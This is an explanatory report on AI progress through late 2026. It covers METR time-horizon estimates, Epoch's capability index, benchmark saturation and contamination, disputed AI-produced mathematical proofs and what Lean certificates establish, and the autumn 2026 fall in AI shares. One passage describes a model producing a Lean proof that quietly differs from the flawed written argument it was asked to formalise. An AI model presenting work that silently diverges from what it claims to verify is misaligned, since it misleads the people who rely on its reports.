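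On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a system that combined a quick model with a reasoning model. The software that chose between the two models broke down on the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, whose manner many users preferred, and restored it for paying customers within days. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore later summed up the common view that GPT-5 had brought only marginal gains in test scores.

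Whether GPT-5's gains were marginal depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150. But o1, on sale since December 2024, scored about 142, so paying users had access to about two-thirds of the improvement eight months before GPT-5 launched. Most people had not used o1. Altman said that before the launch, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on a given day.

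Frequent releases divide the same progress into smaller steps. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* notes that almost three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, while OpenAI announced o3 about three and a half months after o1. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a company that waits 33 months between releases can show a gain of 38 points, while one that releases a model every three and a half months shows about 4 points each time. Each of those smaller launches looks disappointing to anyone who remembers the jump to GPT-4.

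By autumn people were openly talking about another AI winter. Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, described customers stuck in "pilot purgatory", investors looking harder at small start-ups, and doubts that revenue would ever justify the spending. Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester thought customers were correcting exaggerated expectations rather than leaving. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG called it "early spring". Spending was still growing quickly, so this was not a winter in financial terms. The research firm Gartner forecast almost $1.5 trillion worldwide for 2025 and more than $2 trillion for 2026. Landymore writes that Google's Gemini 3 restored some faith in November. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited better pre-training for part of its improvement, which suggests that the plateau Sutskever described was not permanent.

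### What the measurements showed

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had introduced a measure that does not depend on how a launch feels. METR, where they worked, gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on many of the same ones. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve for the probability p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes:

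p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon h is the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, and β determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, recalculated its figures with 228 tasks in place of 170:

| Model | Release | First estimate | January 2026 estimate | Confidence interval |
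|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The intervals are too wide to show that Opus 4.5 was better than GPT-5. But the lowest plausible value for either is above the highest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the horizon rose during the year in which people talked of a wall. It doubled about every 113 days between February and November. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 157 minutes by November. The 2025 estimates are better evidence that growth continued than that it sped up, because the starting figure could also be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

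A forum contributor writing as tdko took METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, a little over two hours, as evidence against the fastest forecasts. Five months later METR raised the estimate by 55 per cent, mainly because it had changed the tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in fitting the curves that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20 per cent (METR 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). Taking the full 20 per cent off Opus 4.5's horizon leaves 256 minutes, still more than four times the February figure.

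*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside analysis, used a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the evidence of progress between GPT-4, whose horizon was under 4 minutes, and the first reasoning models, but not the evidence for 2025, because every horizon in the table is above 30 minutes.

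There are also few long tasks. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them. *How to game the METR plot* argues that one additional success can therefore be enough to keep a new model on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested what happens if the human times are wrong. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

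Epoch's index combines many different tests and so depends less on METR's choice of tasks. It rose throughout the same period:

| From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | o1, December 2024 | 16.5 | about 10 |
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 7.7 | about 11 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 17 | about 16 |

Epoch, which uses all the leading models and not just these four, estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, and that it grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-5 was therefore slightly behind the trend when it came out, so the complaints about it have some basis, but the index shows no sign of a plateau.

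Public models may also understate the recent rate of progress. METR studied Anthropic's internal models in November 2026 and estimated that capability was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone with only the public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. METR redacted many passages of the published study, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning.

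### Reliability and real work

Unreliability was a better argument for the sceptics than the claim that improvement had stopped. A model that succeeds half the time is little use to someone who needs the job done, and Narayanan and colleagues gave the example of a food delivery app that works 80 per cent of the time. On METR's first estimates, the best OpenAI or Anthropic model in August, GPT-5, could complete 25-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. In November the best was Opus 4.5, and the figure was 27 minutes, although the length of task that the best model could complete half the time had doubled.

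In METR's formula, this happens when β falls. With a horizon of 320 minutes, a model completes a 30-minute task 91 per cent of the time if β is 1, but only 81 per cent of the time if β is 0.6. But part of the flattening comes from the method, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks and the curve has to become shallower to fit those failures. When METR treated Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, while its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR found that other reasonable curves would at most double recent 80 per cent horizons, which would still leave the November figure under an hour.

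The tests are also tidier than most work. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee far less time.

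Naam takes this further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in their daily work than the benchmarks suggest. The length of the internal OpenAI tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is probably the best current evidence for the sceptics, because nobody designed the work to be easy to score. It may still understate improvement, since people give AI harder jobs as it improves, and jobs of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

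METR has since tried to include less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks after the old set had become too easy for the strongest models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at work that required judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

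### Which forecasts survived

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. In December 2024 he claimed vindication because the heads of Microsoft and Google had acknowledged diminishing returns (Mind Matters, 2024). He was right that larger models alone would bring smaller gains, and the unreliability he has long complained about persists. But the prediction that AI systems would stop getting much better was wrong. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was also wrong when he told Bloomberg that the very fast progress of earlier years "just wasn't sustainable."

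The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models, such as GPT-5, would disappoint. He withdrew the prediction after o1 and o3, seven months before GPT-5 did disappoint many of its users. However, his original forecast was wrong about the underlying progress.

The industry also made poor forecasts. Companies had said publicly that more data and computation would keep producing better models, but they then needed a different kind of training to keep improving them at the same pace. In October 2024, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, hoped to be "three more steps ahead" by the time rivals caught up with o1. DeepSeek released its rival model, R1, three months later.

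Narayanan and colleagues have the best record, partly because they predicted less. They expected quick gains from reasoning models, concentrated in subjects with checkable answers, and METR's update two years later fits that well. They also thought that better training with software tools might let AI agents build complete applications from a short request, which they now can. They were less accurate in expecting progress to become unpredictable, since Epoch's index has risen quite steadily. Their claim that products and adoption would lag far behind capability is harder to assess. They thought it might take a decade or more to build products that fully used the models of 2024, but Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

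## Results that outsiders cannot easily judge

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, while newspapers were still reporting that AI had hit a wall. The model solved about 72 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, compared with a best score of 4.4 per cent a year earlier. In September, o1 had become the first AI system to beat human specialists on doctoral-level science questions that a web search does not help answer. The new model improved on o1's results by another 10 per cent.

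*Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025), an article in TIME, argues that most people could not notice such gains. Few people do graduate-level science, but anyone can see a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry". Many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after its announcement, and headlines in the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times suggested that AI was slowing down. Lovely fears that politicians will therefore ignore the technology until it causes a disaster. However, he cites headlines rather than a count of articles, and the thin coverage has simpler explanations, since OpenAI announced o3 five days before Christmas and the public could not use it until April.

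The economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* that developers solve the easy problems first. Once a chatbot answers a common question almost perfectly, the answer cannot get much better. Progress on the remaining hard problems, such as those in biology, takes years to affect daily life because new drugs, for example, have to pass clinical trials. Cowen expected people to complain that AI progress was failing them, and he thought they would mostly be wrong.

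Because mistakes compound over long tasks, people with easy questions and people with hard ones can have very different experiences of the same improvement. Here a simple question counts as one step:

| Chance of a mistake per step | Mistakes in 20 simple questions | Success on 50 dependent steps | Success on 500 dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.5% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 61% | 0.7% |
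| 0.1% | 0.02 | 95% | 61% |

If an AI system's chance of a mistake on each question or step falls from 10 to 1 per cent, someone who asks it 20 simple questions will see about two errors before the improvement and probably none after it. Its chance of completing a 50-step task without a mistake rises from about 0.5 to 61 per cent. Another tenfold improvement would give it a similar chance on a 500-step task, but someone asking simple questions would need to ask hundreds of them to notice the change. Real systems can catch some of their own mistakes, so the exact percentages would differ.

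Few surveys have compared what experts and the public believe about the pace of AI progress. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. That question was about AI's effects, though, and people can dislike a technology that they expect to advance quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to comparing beliefs about pace in 2025, when it asked both groups forecasting questions and found that the experts expected much faster progress.

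### Tests with nothing left to measure

Specialists rely on tests to follow progress on hard problems, but tests become saturated. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

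The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch had found errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Astra was tested on a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. But the errors cannot explain much of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent would correspond to about 9 per cent of the sound ones. The larger difficulty is measuring further progress, because a much better model than Astra could gain at most 2.4 points.

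METR's time horizon measurements reached a similar limit in the spring of 2026. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and called any higher value unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Suppose a test has five very long tasks. A model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would complete all five in 77 per cent of tests, and one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time would do so in 17 per cent. A perfect result therefore does little to distinguish the two models. METR added longer tasks in November to address this problem.

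New tests can also confuse outsiders, because scores start again near zero. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to discover, appeared in March 2026. People can solve all of the games, but the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Error rates in speech recognition also jumped when DARPA moved to harder recordings, even though the technology was improving.

### From Erdős problems to 722 manuscripts

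Unsolved mathematical problems cannot saturate in this way, since there is always another one, but there is no answer key for checking a claimed solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as "open", replied that the label meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, and Weil deleted the post.

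OpenAI was more careful four months later, when it tried an internal model on ten research problems set by specialists. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In May, one of its models disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Independent mathematicians verified the proof, and Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* cites a November study in the journal PNAS in which a different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the result in eight attempts.

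In September OpenAI made a much larger claim, saying that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The model produced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, and that OpenAI announced the result to reporters before publishing the proof.

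On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, the published results cover about one in eleven of the problems. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out minor solutions, or lower, because some of the published proofs may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) measures ability more fairly by choosing problems at random.

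One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can find even slightly better approximate answers than existing methods do. Specialists had heard rumours of such a proof, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a related result first. The day after the manuscript's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people could be fairly sure the proof was right although almost nobody understood it. He based his confidence on a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the text full of unclear passages.

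### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The check is mechanical, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) lists three things that the check leaves open. An author can add an extra axiom or tell Lean to skip a step, but readers can find both quite easily. They have more trouble telling whether the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the author forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, the statement becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a trivial proof of it.

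Such mistakes are common. An AI audit found errors in 11 of the 50 statements that researchers had translated by hand and reviewed for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). In another seven, it found that the original *Annals* paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections by early October. Experts therefore still have to read the statement and definitions behind a Lean certificate, but the computer can check the steps of the formal proof.

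Lean can accept a formal version of a proof even when the written proof is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took that as a check on the written proof would have trusted a false calculation.

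Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another, while the Lean code needs five more. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the explanation of it, which other mathematicians would need in order to use its ideas.

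### Which results have held up

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after it released them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others. Sources disagree about who found the error. OpenAI credits its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which relays Scientific American, credits outside experts.

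About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some serious errors and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the groups, found that some manuscripts depend on others that nobody has verified, so errors can spread. If each unverified manuscript independently had a 5 per cent chance of a fatal error, a result that depended on three others as well as its own proof would have only an 81 per cent chance (0.95⁴) of being sound.

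Most of the mistakes found so far have been repairable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking program, OSVerify, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. Ordinary chatbots are less reliable at checking proofs. Three reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong with another AI-assisted proof, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. Chatbots can also be too harsh. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol called one of the high-profile October results "a serious hallucination" when a mathematician asked about it.

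The status of the main claims in early December 2026 was roughly this:

| Claim | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | October 2025 | withdrawn, solutions already in print |
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false | May 2026 | independent mathematicians verified it |
| Navier–Stokes flows can break down | September 2026 | Lean proof, which differs from the written one |
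| 722 manuscripts | October 2026 | three withdrawn, about 42% of main results have Lean proofs |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | October 2026 | accepted by five physicists, importance disputed |
| VP ≠ VNP | November 2026 | Lean proofs from two companies, no documented human review |

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind most of particle physics. The Clay prize requires a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the claim on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which had not yet been published, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

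Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone". Peter Woit of Columbia University disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He quotes a passage in the official problem that excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. If Woit has classified the proof correctly, it can be free of errors and still not solve the first part of the prize problem. Lean cannot settle this dispute because it is about the theorem's significance.

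The VP ≠ VNP conjecture is an algebraic relative of the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check also has a solution that is easy to find. OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of it on the same day, and three independently written checking programs accepted Anthropic's, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Two companies reaching the same answer separately is better evidence than either proof alone.

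Even OpenAI does not always know what it has published. On 24 November it released a paper on the fastest possible way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The paper argues that for grids with n rows and n columns, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as n^(9/4). A passage in its summary also implies that a circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs a number of components that grows faster than the length of the list. Computer scientists had been trying to prove a limit of that kind since the early 1970s.

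Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed the passage. Zamir called the paper confusing and badly written, but he is sure the hidden result is correct and thinks it may matter more than anything OpenAI's models had solved before. Nobody has formally reviewed it yet. The Lean proof covers only a version of the matrix result without division. Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims a limit of n² instead.

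### Scores and discoveries in dispute

When outsiders cannot easily judge results, they can miss good ones and also accept weak claims. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had measured two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The harness, which accounts for the difference, is the software that connects a model to the test's games and manages what the model remembers. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the higher one may be closer to what OpenAI's whole system can do. Both are far above the score of 0.5 per cent in March, but a reader who saw only the higher one would think that Astra had almost no room left to improve on the test.

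SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which o3 scored 72 per cent, turned out to have two faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that wrote only correct programs might score no more than about 84 per cent. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores. Nobody can say how much of the rise from 4.4 to 72 per cent came from memorisation. METR's time horizons, which rose over the following year on a different set of tasks, are better evidence that models had improved at programming.

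Lovely's TIME article also had a weak source. It cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI sped up scientific discovery. TIME later removed the reference and said that MIT had retracted the paper. The paper supported Lovely's argument, and few readers could have checked it.

Several disputes are about credit. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.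 Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper citation.

An enzyme or a theorem can be genuine whoever had the idea, but a dispute over who had it affects what the discovery shows about the AI's ability. Completing a specialist's nearly finished argument takes less ability than starting from nothing, and the published result can look the same in both cases. Chat logs and dated drafts would help settle who contributed what, but the companies and researchers hold most of them. An outside team can also give the problem to a model that has not seen the disputed work and count how often it succeeds.

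## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached a record high on 6 October 2026, the day OpenAI released its 722 mathematics manuscripts. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by 20 November the company had lost 47.5 per cent, or more than $2.5 trillion, of its market value. Over the same period the Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted towards technology companies, fell 17.9 per cent, and the S&P 500, which covers large American companies of all kinds, fell 11.6 per cent.

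### From the October peak to early December

Parts of the boom had ended earlier. Shares in Micron, which makes memory chips, almost quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value, as James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal noted in a column republished by Mint (2026). In *Nvidia stock crash*, Gupta dates the wider sell-off to October, when it became clear that the United States would have to raise interest rates further to control inflation.

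On 12 November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, stepped down during a scandal over a romantic relationship. Politicians were also asking how some of the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Huang later said he did not believe he had given the woman confidential information. Nvidia reported strong quarterly results the following week, but its shares kept falling.

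Anthropic went public while AI shares were falling. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share on 18 November, above the range it had first proposed. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). When trading began the next day, the shares reached $115.10 but closed at $97.17. The sale raised more than any previous stock-market debut. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) puts the total at $93.5 billion, including extra shares for the banks that managed the sale.

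On 20 November Nvidia fell 14 per cent, the Nasdaq 5.3 per cent and Anthropic 8.5 per cent. Three days later Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and the company gained nearly $1 trillion in value in a day, its largest percentage rise in 23 years. Prices in International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* imply that Nvidia had lost more than half that gain by that Wednesday morning.

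Prices then recovered for a few days. By 1 December Nvidia was about 34 per cent below its record close, and Anthropic was at $110.76 after briefly dropping below $83, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). On 4 December a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets set off another fall. Nvidia lost 7.8 per cent that day and CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them, lost 12.2 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026). The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 and the Nasdaq at 24,187, still about 6 and 4 per cent higher, respectively, than at the start of the year.

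### The proposed causes

Investors doubted that data centres would earn back their cost. The consulting firm Bain had estimated that the industry needed $2 trillion of annual revenue to fund its building plans and would fall $800 billion short. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that estimate in December 2025, ten months before Nvidia's peak, so the doubt helps explain why AI shares could fall so far but not why they started falling in October.

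Debt makes disappointing revenue more dangerous, because a company that borrowed to build a data centre, rather than using its own profits, has to pay interest while it waits for customers. By late 2025 companies were taking on about $100 billion of AI-related debt a quarter. Meta alone sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and arranged another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet.

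Rising interest rates hurt AI companies more than most because much of their expected profit lies far in the future. At a rate of 5 per cent, $100 of profit in ten years' time is worth about $61 today. At 6 per cent it is worth $56, or 9 per cent less. The same rise reduces the value of $100 of profit in two years' time by only 2 per cent. A rise of one percentage point would therefore be far too small to halve Nvidia's share price on its own. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI similarly said that most of the stress was not due to the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, but that the timing of the stress was no coincidence.

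Investors also had two political worries. In the midterm elections in early November, voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on new data centres, which can stop even a well-funded project. On 24 November the American government barred a Singapore unit of Alibaba and Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, from buying advanced AI chips. Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but they could help American AI companies that are short of chips, so they are a poor explanation for an industry-wide fall.

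The scandal at Nvidia deepened a decline that had already begun. Gupta writes that the shares had fallen more than 30 per cent since the story about Huang broke in early November. If the total fall was 47.5 per cent, they had lost up to a quarter of their value before then. Nvidia's good results did not settle the matter, because on 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, was investigating the company's accounting. Two weeks later, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly report. None of these accounts cites that summer's pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic as a cause of the fall.

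### How money circulates between suppliers and customers

Reuters also named circular financing as a cause of the November fall. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. The best-known example is Nvidia's 2025 plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which intended to buy more Nvidia chips.

Anthropic's share offering included a similar arrangement. Alongside the public sale, seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares directly from Anthropic. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. These shares have no votes, according to trend's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026). For Google, the money moves like this:

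1. Google pays Anthropic for new shares.
2. Anthropic pays Google for computing capacity under a long-term contract.
3. Google records the payment as revenue and uses some of it to buy more of its own AI chips, which Broadcom helps to design and TSMC makes.
4. Broadcom and TSMC, which also bought Anthropic shares, record revenue too.

The companies are connected in other ways. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it.

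A circular deal can make a supplier look more profitable than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip maker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker records $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, and owns shares it values at $10 billion. But the $10 billion it received for the chips was its own money, so it has $4 billion less cash than before. If the start-up does well, the shares may turn out to be a bargain. If it fails, the chip maker has to write off the $10 billion and also loses a customer.

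How much this matters depends on how much money comes from outside the circle. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, more than the $26 billion from its suppliers, and most of that revenue came from businesses that use Claude for software and office work. Some of it is insecure. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include other AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers. Still, Anthropic depends less on circular money than the start-up in the example does.

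### From share prices to research budgets

A fall in share prices does not directly take money from a company, because investors mostly trade shares with one another. Mackintosh explains that the damage could spread if companies cut their investment plans, which would hurt their suppliers and the suppliers' lenders and reduce demand further. Research budgets would be affected last. By 4 December capital had become more expensive for weaker companies, but there was no clear evidence of the later steps.

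After its shares fall 47.5 per cent, a company has to issue about 1.9 times as many to raise the same sum, so existing owners give up more of the business. Loans also cost more when lenders see greater risk. CoreWeave's shares more than quadrupled after its debut in 2025 but were back at their starting price by late November. Fewer companies were going public than in the summer. The strongest companies could still raise money. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its public offering and another $26 billion from its suppliers during the worst week of the sell-off, although there had been talk of a valuation of up to $2 trillion. On 1 December Amazon was seeking $13 billion through notes that investors can exchange for shares.

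If capital becomes too expensive, developers cancel data centres. But cancellations alone would be weak evidence of a crisis because developers announce far more than they can build. In *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026), the technology writer Ed Zitron reports that by February developers had planned 190 gigawatts of data centres, and that Huang has put the cost of each gigawatt at $80 to $100 billion. Zitron puts the total at $9.5 to $15 trillion, but his own figures give $15 to $19 trillion. Bloomberg's estimate for the whole building boom was $3 trillion, which would pay for 30 to 38 gigawatts at Huang's prices, less than a fifth of the plans.

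Developers were still signing large deals in December. The data-centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier models on 1 December, and shares in the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy rose 18 per cent on a report that SpaceX would use its equipment at an AI data centre in Texas. The market reports of Bomey, The Business Times and Los Angeles Times mention no large project that a developer had cancelled for lack of money. That is mildly reassuring, though a company may take months to cancel a project it has begun planning. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta usually give detailed annual spending plans in late January or early February, so their 2027 budgets will be a better test of whether investment is holding up.

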